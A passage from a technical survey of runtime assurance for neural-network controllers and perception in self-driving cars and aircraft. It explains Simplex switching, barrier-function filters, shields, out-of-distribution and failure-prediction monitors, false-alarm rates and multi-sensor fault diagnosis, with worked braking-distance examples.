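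Driving has no equivalent check, since a program cannot verify that a steering command is the right one. Sha's solution is to ask the easier question of whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover if the system carried out the command. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the command gets "the benefit of doubt", even if it may be poor. For example, a command to take a wrong turning at a safe speed would pass.

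Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

### How Simplex works

Simplex combines an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor uses two sets of states, where a state means the positions and speeds that matter for safety. What Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the system can continue to obey the rules. A car heading for a wall two feet away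 at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

At every step, the system does the following:

1. The sensors measure the current state.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next step.
4. If that state is in the fallback controller's safe set, the command goes through. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
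5. Once the system is well inside the safe set again, the monitor may return control to the learned controller.

The safe set depends on the fallback controller, because a better fallback can recover from more states. Finding the set is often the hardest part of the design. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are proofs that a system under a given controller cannot cross a certain boundary.

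Sha lists three conditions for the trusted parts: the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt them, they must run on time, and they must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The old failure classes therefore still matter in this view, but they apply to the monitor and the fallback controller, which are small enough for engineers to analyse with established methods.

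### When the braking car must switch

Suppose a neural network now controls the speed of the braking car, and the fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, gives the monitor the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle. The car moves at speed *v*. Its brakes take hold a time τ after a measurement and then slow the car at a rate *a*.

During the delay the car travels *v*τ. Braking from speed *v* to a standstill then takes *v*²/(2*a*). The fallback controller can avoid the obstacle only if

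*d* ≥ *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 15 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this gives

15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

A monitor that waits until it measures less than 21.75 metres will switch too late. If it checks every 50 milliseconds, the car travels 75 centimetres between checks. It could measure 22 metres, leave the network in control, and measure only 21.25 metres at the next check. The car would then reach the obstacle at about 2.4 metres a second. The monitor therefore has to allow for the distance travelled before the next check and switch at 22.5 metres. If the network might accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared during that interval, the threshold rises to 22.9 metres.

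The rule does not mention the network, so it holds whatever the network does. It does depend on the brakes and the road:

| Speed | Distance needed, braking at 6 m/s² | Distance needed, braking at 4 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 10.3 m | 14.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 21.75 m | 31.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 37.3 m | 54.0 m |

If the designer assumed braking at 6 metres per second squared and a wet road allows only 4, a car that starts the procedure 21.75 metres from the obstacle hits it at 8.7 metres per second (31 kilometres per hour), whether the network is working perfectly or not at all.

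### How the variants differ

Proving that a fallback controller always works can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that avoids the need for this proof by checking each backup plan during operation. The learned controller proposes a command, and a second program, which may also be a neural network, extends it into a complete plan that ends in a permanently safe condition. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and the system carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

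In the braking car, a plan could be "hold this speed for 50 milliseconds, then brake until stopped and stay there". At 30 metres the checker accepts this plan, because the car needs 22.5 metres to carry it out. The checker keeps accepting such plans until less than 22.5 metres remain. It then rejects the new plan, and the car follows the stored one, whose next command is to brake. Safety follows by induction, because the system starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan.

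Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation on groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. Without the checker, two aircraft collided. With it, 15 aircraft crossed a circle in a roundabout-like pattern while staying 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart.

A safety filter changes a command only as much as it needs to, instead of handing control to another controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires that *h* not fall too quickly:

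d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. The constant γ sets how strict the filter is. For the braking car, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance left over after a full stop. If *u* is the acceleration that the network asks for, the requirement becomes

*u* ≤ −*a* + *a*γ*h*/*v*

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 15 metres a second, the limits are:

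| Distance to obstacle | Distance left over (*h*) | Highest acceleration allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 21.25 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the network commands a constant speed at 30 metres, the filter changes the command to gentle braking. Simplex would not act until about 19 metres, when it would brake fully. The filter gives a smoother ride but interferes much earlier.

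Shields come from reinforcement learning. Designers usually divide the possible states into a finite number of groups and work out which actions are safe in each. For the car, a table could show for every combination of distance and speed whether the network may accelerate, hold its speed or only brake. The shield blocks any other action. According to Hobbs and colleagues, researchers often use shields during training, when a controller is still trying out actions at random.

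| Design | What engineers prepare in advance | What the system checks | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplex | A verified fallback controller and its safe set | Whether the next state is in the safe set | Which controller is in charge |
| Black-box Simplex | A model of the system and a trusted checker | A complete backup plan | Which plan it follows |
| Barrier-function filter | A barrier function and a model | How quickly a command approaches the edge | The command, as little as possible |
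| Shield | A list of safe actions for each state | Whether the action is on the list | The action, if it is not |

All four need an accurate model of how the system moves, and their basic forms assume the measured state is correct.

### Tests on aircraft, a pendulum and a rover

Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. A run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

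The unreliable controller in this case was a person. Supporters would say this makes no difference, because the system reacts to where the aircraft is going regardless of who is flying it. But one rescue doesn't show how often the system works, and avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding pedestrians in one respect, since the ground doesn't move.

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex around neural networks on two machines. In each machine, software called a hypervisor divided one chip into two isolated parts. The network ran in one part, and the monitor and fallback controller ran in the other.

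In the first machine, a network with 769 parameters balanced a rod upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback controller should be able to recover. The monitor switched to the fallback controller when the index reached 1 and, to prevent rapid switching, returned to the network only when the index had fallen to 0.1. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback controller then recovered it.

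The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time, so Simplex can handle crashes and missed deadlines with the same switch it uses for dangerous commands. The slowest of 10,000 commands took 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond period.

This version did not meet all the conditions for a guarantee. The monitor tested the current state rather than the predicted one, because computing time was limited and the difference had never mattered in experiments. The researchers checked the edge of the recoverable region by sampling it with the model's parameters varied by 5%. They found no mistakes but acknowledged that sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

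The second machine was a small rover that drove a 20-metre course in a corridor. Its monitor used only lidar and defined three zones around the rover, with speed limits of 1.5 and 1 metres a second in the outer two and a stop in the innermost. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed in the bends, and the rover finished the course without a collision or a stop.

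Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre a second in normal operation. Part of the safety argument therefore still depends on the network's speed limit, which did not hold under the simulated attack.

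### Moving the idea to perception

Simplex was designed for controllers, but the main example in this dispute is a detector that misses a person. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to obstacle detection in *Perception Simplex*. They looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian, whom it ended up ignoring.

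Bansal and colleagues' safety layer groups lidar points into obstacles by geometry, using an algorithm that needs no training. It can't tell a person from a post, but they show that a car can avoid collisions if it knows which space is occupied. Engineers therefore don't have to specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is one of the main difficulties in verifying a learned detector. Salay and Czarnecki's proposal to detect all obstacles within 10 metres follows the same reasoning.

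The algorithm is simple enough to analyse. It always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the lidar and the algorithm. This leads to a speed limit. Suppose *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres (values chosen only for illustration). The algorithm then detects an obstacle 0.6 metres high from 25 metres away. With the braking rule above, the car can stop in that distance from 16.2 metres a second, or 58 kilometres an hour. A person lying on the road might be only 0.3 metres high. The algorithm is certain to detect such a person only from 10 metres, which limits the car to 35 kilometres an hour.

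If the safety layer finds an obstacle that the network has missed, it stops the car. It has no lane information, so it may also stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these stops by letting the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. In a second extension, the safety layer reports the obstacle to the driving software, which can plan a way around it.

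The researchers tested the use of lanes in a driving simulator. They recorded the network's actions on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. They ran each combination in the table ten times.

| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Collisions, obstacle beside lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
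| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex (lanes) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's lane, no protected car could complete the route, because each run ended once the car stopped. The researchers tested the second extension in a different simulator, with software that could plan a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

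Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, since a system that crashed in a quarter of its runs would complete ten without a crash in about one attempt in 18. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the sensors do not fail and that obstacles are standing still or moving away. The guarantee does not cover a person pushing a bicycle across the road unless engineers extend it. The simulated lidar also measured only twice a second. A car moving at 15 metres a second travels 7.5 metres between measurements, and a designer would have to add this to the switching distance.

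### When the monitor depends on the network

These guarantees fail if the monitor gets its information from the component it checks. Suppose the braking car has no lidar, and its monitor takes distances from the camera network's list of pedestrians. If the network misses the person with the bicycle, the monitor has no distance to put into the formula, so it treats the road as clear and never switches. The car hits her at 15 metres a second, although the formula, the monitor and the fallback controller all work correctly.

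A wrong distance has nearly the same effect. Suppose the network places every pedestrian 18 metres too far away. The monitor triggers braking when the reported distance falls to 21.75 metres, but the real distance is then only 3.75 metres. The car travels 3 metres before the brakes engage, which leaves 75 centimetres for braking. It hits the pedestrian at 14.7 metres a second, hardly slower than without a monitor.

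In these cases the design relies on the network to report distances correctly, so the designer has not assumed that the network can fail in any possible way. The design excludes the value failures that matter most. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also place a Simplex layer around learned components in their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They warn that uncertainty in perception carries over into the model of the surroundings that later checks rely on.

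Dependence can be less obvious than a shared list of distances. In their 2026 paper, Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a network of functions, with arrows showing where a fault can spread. They then ask which learned outputs the safety layer may use. It may not use any output that also feeds the obstacle detector. Suppose one learned program cleans up the sensor data for both. If it fails and the detector fails with it, the probability of a wrong driving decision is

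*f*₁ × *f*₃

*f*₁ is the probability that the detector's fault spreads to the decision, and *f*₃ is the probability that the clean-up program's fault spreads to the safety layer. If *f*₁ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, the resulting probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Under the paper's assumptions, it is zero if the safety layer does its own processing.

Lane detection passes this test because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other. But the guarantee holds only when the detected lanes are correct. If the lane boundaries are in the wrong place, the safety layer could treat a person in front of the car as being in the next lane and only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lanes to drive safely in any case, just as it needs working brakes.

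That is reasonable, but their test checks only for a path between the two functions, not for a common source. In the experiments, a single end-to-end model produced both the lanes and the obstacles. If the two outputs share some of the model's layers, one unusual scene could make both outputs wrong at once. The proof would still hold because it does not cover simultaneous failures, but these would be more common than a designer who treats the two functions as independent would expect.

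### When two situations look the same

Separate sensors only partly solve the problem, because they too can give the same readings in a safe and a dangerous situation. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, manuscript marked "Draft v0.5") calculates how much this limits any monitor.

Suppose heavy rain makes an empty road hard to tell from a road with a person on it. Driving on is safe in the first situation and not in the second. Let *ᾱ* be an upper limit on the probability that the monitor approves something unsafe when the person is there. Let *β* be the largest acceptable probability that it refuses to let the car drive on when the road is empty. Finally, let *δ* measure how different the sensor data are in the two situations, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Then

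*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The monitor receives only the data, so its probability of approving "drive on" can differ between the two situations by at most *δ*. That probability is at least 1 − *β* on the empty road and at most *ᾱ* when the person is there. Therefore 1 − *β* can be no larger than *ᾱ* + *δ*.

Suppose *δ* is 0.9, so the data usually reveal the person. If the designer allows the monitor to miss her once in 1,000 times, it must refuse to drive on at least 9.9% of the time when the road is empty. If *δ* is 0, that minimum rises to 99.9%. These limits apply to any monitor using the same data, however intelligent it is.

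The manuscript is an early draft, but readers can check this inequality in a few lines. Applying it is harder, because nobody knows the exact value of *δ* for a camera in the rain. The original Simplex design avoids this problem by assuming that the monitor knows the full state. Wan and colleagues treat Simplex, barrier-function filters and shields as special cases of their analysis.

They also point out a problem with monitors that sometimes approve an unsafe command by mistake. Suppose this happens with 5% of unsafe commands, and a learned controller keeps proposing new commands until the monitor accepts one. If all its proposals are unsafe and the mistakes are independent, the probability that one gets through is

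1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of approving each unsafe command, a controller that keeps proposing unsafe commands has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved in 10 proposals and a 92% chance in 50. The controller need not be malicious, since many planners try again after a rejection. The monitor therefore has to limit the probability that any command it approves is unsafe. Synergistic Simplex also allows the driving software to propose a second plan, but its proof avoids this problem by assuming that the check never approves an unsafe action.

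Wan and colleagues stress that such systems can still operate safely, and describe three ways to do so. Designers can exclude the ambiguous situation in advance, the system can take only actions that are safe in both situations, or it can switch to its fallback. For the braking car, designers could rule out self-driving in heavy rain, or the car could slow down. If its sensors reliably detect people only within 10 metres, it can drive at 35 kilometres an hour and still stop for anyone standing in the road.

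Supporters of Simplex can also add a simple, separate sensor to make the two situations easier to tell apart, which increases *δ* in the inequality. Lidar doesn't need daylight, so it can detect a person at night whom a camera would miss. Nesti and colleagues keep camera images out of their monitor because lighting affects images and distances from cameras are less accurate. But heavy rain scatters laser light too, so lidar helps less in the example of the rainy road.

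### The cost of needless switching

A checker that rejected every plan and always used the backup planner would never approve a dangerous command, and Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their safety proof would hold for it. They therefore also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the checker and backup planner are as good as possible. Real checkers use approximations and reject some safe plans.

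A monitor that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour. If only one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the car brakes hard for no reason about every 80 minutes. The switching rule above classifies every such stop as safe because it doesn't include the traffic behind the car.

Designers can reduce false alarms by giving the monitor more information, as Synergistic Simplex does, or by shrinking its safety margins, as Nesti and colleagues did at the sides of their rover. More information makes the monitor more complex and may make it depend on learned components. Smaller margins leave less room for errors in the model. A better learned controller also reduces false alarms because it approaches the edge of the safe set less often, but it does not reduce those caused by the monitor's own sensors.

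### When there is no safe fallback

Simplex needs a condition in which the system can stay safe. A small delivery robot can stop and wait, and a drone may be able to land. An aeroplane must keep flying, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person takes over. This is safe in their model, where the aircraft can circle forever, but real aircraft run out of fuel. Stopping is not always safe on the ground either, because a car that stops in a fast lane or on a level crossing may be hit.

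The guarantee also requires that the system start inside the safe set, and other people's actions can take it outside. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres in front of the car, which is travelling at 15 metres a second. The car needs 21.75 metres to stop, so the fallback controller cannot prevent the collision by braking. After the delay, the car has 7 metres left in which to brake, and it hits the child at 11.9 metres a second, or 43 kilometres an hour.

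To cover this case, the monitor would have to treat every parked van as if a child might be behind it and limit the car to 35 kilometres an hour when passing at that distance. Even that limit assumes the child stops in front of the car instead of running towards it. How cautious the monitor should be therefore depends on what the designers assume about children and vans, and this part of the safety case stays the same however they treat the network's failures.

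## Can wrong outputs be detected while the system runs?

If a monitor could flag every wrong list of pedestrians as it appeared, the disagreement over failure classes would matter much less. The brake controller would discard each flagged list, turning a value failure into an omission, which engineers already know how to handle. If most wrong lists go unflagged, "value failure" is still the correct name but gives a designer little help. Researchers have built many monitors for learned components, and their usefulness depends on what they measure and how many false alarms the car can tolerate.

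### What the monitors measure

The cheapest monitor uses the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score *v* for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

P(class *j*) = e^(*vⱼ*/*T*) / Σᵢ e^(*vᵢ*/*T*)

*T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the raw scores are 3 for "person" and 0 for "background", which gives a confidence of 0.95. If only 82% of such answers are right, engineers can set *T* to 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.82. This adjustment, called calibration, makes confidence match accuracy on average, but with two classes it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. A threshold on the calibrated scores therefore separates right answers from wrong ones no better than a threshold on the raw scores. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception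 Functions*, against using raw scores to detect failures, because a network can be wrong with high confidence.

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. Engineers train five networks, for example, from different random starting values and run all of them on every frame. If the networks put the probability of a person at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the spread is large, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. If all five give 0.5, the average is the same but there is no spread, and the image is probably ambiguous. Five networks that need 25 milliseconds each would take 125 milliseconds on a single chip, so the braking car would need more hardware to meet its deadline.

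Other monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data. A network converts each image into a list of internal numbers, called features, which are usually similar for similar images. One common method, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to, for example, the fifth-closest stored set. A large distance triggers an alarm.

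Plausibility checks look at the output instead. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, describe one that calculates an object's acceleration from its speed in successive frames and raises an alarm if the result is physically impossible. The smallest sudden speed error that this check is certain to detect is

smallest error = *a* δ*t* + √2 Δ*v*

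where *a* is the acceleration limit, δ*t* the time between frames and Δ*v* the uncertainty of each speed measurement. With a limit of 8 metres per second squared, 50 milliseconds between frames and an uncertainty of 1 metre a second, it is 1.8 metres a second. Buerkle and colleagues treat errors of about 3 metres a second as critical, since that is roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one.

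The monitor can detect a constant speed error only by comparing the object's position with where its reported speed would have taken it, because the error produces no impossible acceleration. An error of 3 metres a second shifts the predicted position by 15 centimetres in one frame, which measurement noise can hide, but by 1.5 metres in half a second.

The same system also compares the list of objects with lidar. It divides the ground around the car into cells and marks those where the laser hit something. An occupied cell that no listed object covers suggests a missed object, and a listed object with no occupied cell suggests a ghost. With cells 20 centimetres wide, a safety margin of 10 centimetres and an uncertainty of 30 centimetres in the object's outline, the check is certain to find position errors of

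√2 × (0.2 + 0.1) + 0.3 = 0.72 m

if they make the object seem farther away than it is. That is below the 1 metre that Buerkle and colleagues consider critical, about half the width of a lane. Errors that make an object seem too close are harder to find, but they usually just make the car more cautious.

| Monitor | What it measures | A missed person it would not flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | The network's score for each detection | One for whom the network produced no candidate |
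| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | One whom all the networks miss |
| Distance from training data | How unusual the image is | One in an ordinary scene |
| Plausibility over time | Whether objects move in a possible way | One whom the detector never found |
| Sensor comparison | Whether another sensor's data match the list | One outside the other sensor's range |

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

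Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that differ from the training data, in the hope that networks make most of their mistakes on such inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from two other tasks, using the example of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One is checking that the aircraft is within its operational design domain, and the other is predicting whether the network will get a given image wrong.

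An unfamiliar input need not lead to a wrong output. If developers train a pedestrian detector only on summer images, a person in a heavy winter coat is an unfamiliar input, but the detector may still find her. A monitor that stops the car in that case has correctly recognised the unfamiliar input but raised a false alarm about the detector's output.

A wrong output can also come from a familiar input. On a clear day in an ordinary street, the detector may miss a man who is half hidden by a parked van, even though the training set contains thousands of similar scenes. A monitor that measures distance from the training data would not flag the image.

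The two sometimes coincide. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network that labels every part of a street scene but has no label for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they discard. It warns that very good results at recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual methods do not even measure unfamiliarity. Some measure the network's uncertainty, which can be high for a blurred image of a familiar object. Others measure distance between features, but a large distance doesn't prove that an image is unfamiliar. According to Li and colleagues, this mismatch causes errors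 that larger models, more data and better estimates of uncertainty cannot remove.

Dario and colleagues also relate monitoring to the older classes of fault. They can usually classify an input from outside the operational design domain as an interaction fault, one that comes from the system's surroundings. It is much harder to find inputs that activate a development fault but lie within the domain and resemble the training data, such as the man behind the van.

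### Benchmark results

Results for out-of-distribution monitors vary widely with the network and the test images. Henriksson and colleagues trained four classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and added three monitors, one of which used the classifier's plain confidence score. They set each monitor to reject 95% of a set of unfamiliar images and counted how many familiar ones it also rejected. When the unfamiliar images were random noise, a method called ODIN rejected 0.54% of the familiar images on one network and 99.76% on another. When they were photographs from a different collection, every combination of monitor and network rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar images. These tests covered only the classification of whole images, so they don't show whether a monitor would detect that a system had missed a pedestrian.

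Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors directly on people the detector missed. The detector was YOLOv8, and the test set was 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO, showing 10,777 people. Their own monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. Two more networks convert both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between the lists. The researchers labelled a training image unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it, so the monitor learned to produce large angles for such images.

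Every monitor was set to reject 5% of the safe images in a validation set. The evaluation then measured what share of the people in the accepted images the detector had found. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people on COCO.

| Monitor | COCO photographs | Bad weather | Average of six altered styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |
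| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |

KNN, GRAM and ViM, which detect unusual features, hardly improved on having no monitor. This supports the argument of Guérin and colleagues, because most of the detector's misses evidently happened in images that these methods did not flag as unusual. The new monitor did much better on the ordinary photographs. The published figures imply that the images it rejected contained at least two thirds of the people the detector had missed, and at least 24% of all the people. A car with this monitor would therefore often have to do without its detector.

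The six altered styles include cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as bad weather. Zimmermann and colleagues claim large margins over the other methods on these styles, but their method's average lead over KNN is only 1.4 percentage points, and both KNN and ViM did better on sketches. A monitor trained to recognise a detector's mistakes may also become unreliable when the images change.

A benchmark on driving images gave worse results. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used BDD100K, a collection of road scenes, and a YOLOv5 detector. Their monitors did not examine the detector's features or output. They predicted from the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur whether the detector would miss an object. The researchers reported gains in safety and losses of availability as shares of all frames, from which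 one can calculate detection and false-alarm rates:

| Monitor | Share of wrong frames flagged | Share of correct frames flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 51% | 39% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Salvi and colleagues' fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% |

A random monitor should flag about the same share of wrong frames as of correct ones. All five rows should imply the same number of wrong frames, but the implied share ranges from 40% to 47%, so small differences in this table mean little. None of the monitors showed a clear ability to tell wrong frames from correct ones.

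Salvi and colleagues also looked only at misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about one frame in 200, roughly a dozen frames in all. The neural network flagged about 85% of them, but it also raised false alarms in 77% of all frames. The fuzzy rules raised few false alarms but flagged none of the dangerous misses. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain in safety to having already restricted the detector to conditions in which it was reliable. It may have been reliable at avoiding dangerous misses, but it still missed something in at least four out of ten frames.

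### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor that is much better than these can produce mostly false alarms, because wrong outputs are rare. Suppose one of the braking car's frames in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of wrong frames and 5% of correct ones. Among 100,000 frames, 100 are wrong and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 correct frames. The share of alarms that are real is

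90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

Of the monitor's alarms, 98.2% are false. At 72,000 frames an hour, it raises about 3,600 false alarms, or one every second, so a car that braked on every alarm could not drive.

For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one correct frame in 1,000. Improving the detector lowers the share of real alarms, because there are fewer wrong frames to flag while the number of false alarms stays the same.

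Buerkle and colleagues suggest a less drastic response than braking, in which the planning software makes a worst-case assumption about whichever value is in doubt. For example, if the monitor flags a pedestrian's speed, the software could plan as if the pedestrian were about to walk into the road. This works when alarms are specific and fairly rare. If an alarm came every second and the car slowed down a little each time, it would always be driving slowly.

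### Waiting for repeated alarms

The brake controller can also wait until the monitor has flagged several frames in a row. If the monitor's mistakes were independent from frame to frame, the number of false triggers would fall very quickly:

| Alarms required in a row | False triggers per hour | Chance of flagging a lasting error at the first opportunity | Added delay | Distance travelled at 15 m/s |
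| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,600 | 90% | none | none |
| 2 | 180 | 81% | 50 ms | 0.75 m |
| 3 | 9 | 73% | 100 ms | 1.5 m |
| 5 | 0.02 (one in 44 hours) | 59% | 200 ms | 3 m |

Requiring five alarms in a row would make the monitor usable, but the car would travel 3 metres in the meantime. That delay is sometimes acceptable. In an example by Salvi and colleagues, the car's tracker keeps tracking a stopped car for nine frames after the detector loses it, and a crash becomes unavoidable only after five more misses. The delay is harder to accept when the detector has never found a person in the car's path.

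In practice, the monitor's mistakes are correlated because successive frames look almost the same. If an odd shadow causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose each false alarm lasts half a second, or ten frames. The false alarms on 5% of correct frames then form 360 episodes an hour, each long enough to satisfy the five-alarm rule, so the car still brakes for no reason every ten seconds on average. If the 10% of wrong frames that the monitor doesn't flag all show the same few people, waiting for more frames will not help it catch those errors either.

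### Modules that test each other

Comparing several sensors can detect an error and also show which output is wrong. In the 1960s, Preparata, Metze and Chien studied computers made of many processors that test one another, where a faulty processor may report a wrong result when it tests another. They asked how many faulty processors one can identify from the syndrome, the pattern of test results. *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, by Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, applies this theory to driving software. A system is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies the faults correctly when there are at most κ of them.

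For a small example, take a camera detector, a lidar detector and a radar detector that all watch the same stretch of road, with a test comparing each pair of outputs:

| What is wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | agree | agree | agree |
| Camera | differ | differ | agree |
| Lidar | differ | agree | differ |
| Radar | agree | differ | differ |
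| Camera and lidar, in the same way | agree | differ | differ |

If at most one detector is wrong, each pattern has only one explanation. If two can be wrong, the last two rows are indistinguishable, and the monitor would blame the radar when it was the only detector to find the person. The system is therefore 1-diagnosable. In general, with *N* possible faults and tests that each compare two of them, the theory requires

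κ ≤ (*N* − 1)/2

and every possible fault must take part in at least κ tests. A further condition ensures that the tests connect enough different faults. The formula gives the same number as a majority vote, in which 2*f* + 1 replicas tolerate *f* wrong ones.

The number of faults a monitor can identify also depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues applied the theory to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo detects obstacles with a camera module, a lidar module, a radar module and a fourth module that merges their results. Each module's output can contain a missing or extra object, a wrong position or a wrong class. The researchers compared all six pairs of outputs for each of these three problems, which gave 18 tests.

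If a test always fails when either output is wrong, the monitor is guaranteed to identify up to five faults. If the test may pass when both are wrong, the guarantee falls to three faults. If the test may pass whenever anything is wrong, the monitor is not guaranteed to identify any. These numbers count individual faults rather than modules, so an object that the camera misses counts as two faults, one in the module and one in its output. The third assumption is the weakest and the easiest to satisfy in practice, and the experiments with the guaranteed method used it.

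They therefore also used a probabilistic method. It learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then finds the most probable explanation of the results. Suppose a test that compares camera and lidar has a 90% chance of detecting a camera error and a 5% chance of a false alarm caused by the lidar output. If only the camera is wrong, the test still passes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so the method treats a pass as evidence against a camera error but not as proof.

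The researchers ran Apollo in a simulator, in scenes such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, and collected 1,650 sets of test results. The probabilistic method classified 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, compared with 92.4% for a simple rule that always attributes the fault to the less reliable of two disagreeing modules. These scores overstate performance because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The probabilistic method found about 67% of the faults that were present (recall), and about 85% of the faults it reported were real (precision).

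Raising an alarm whenever any test failed correctly determined whether anything was wrong in 89.1% of cases, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic method. The probabilistic method sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. That is often correct when real faults are rare, but these scenes were designed to cause faults.

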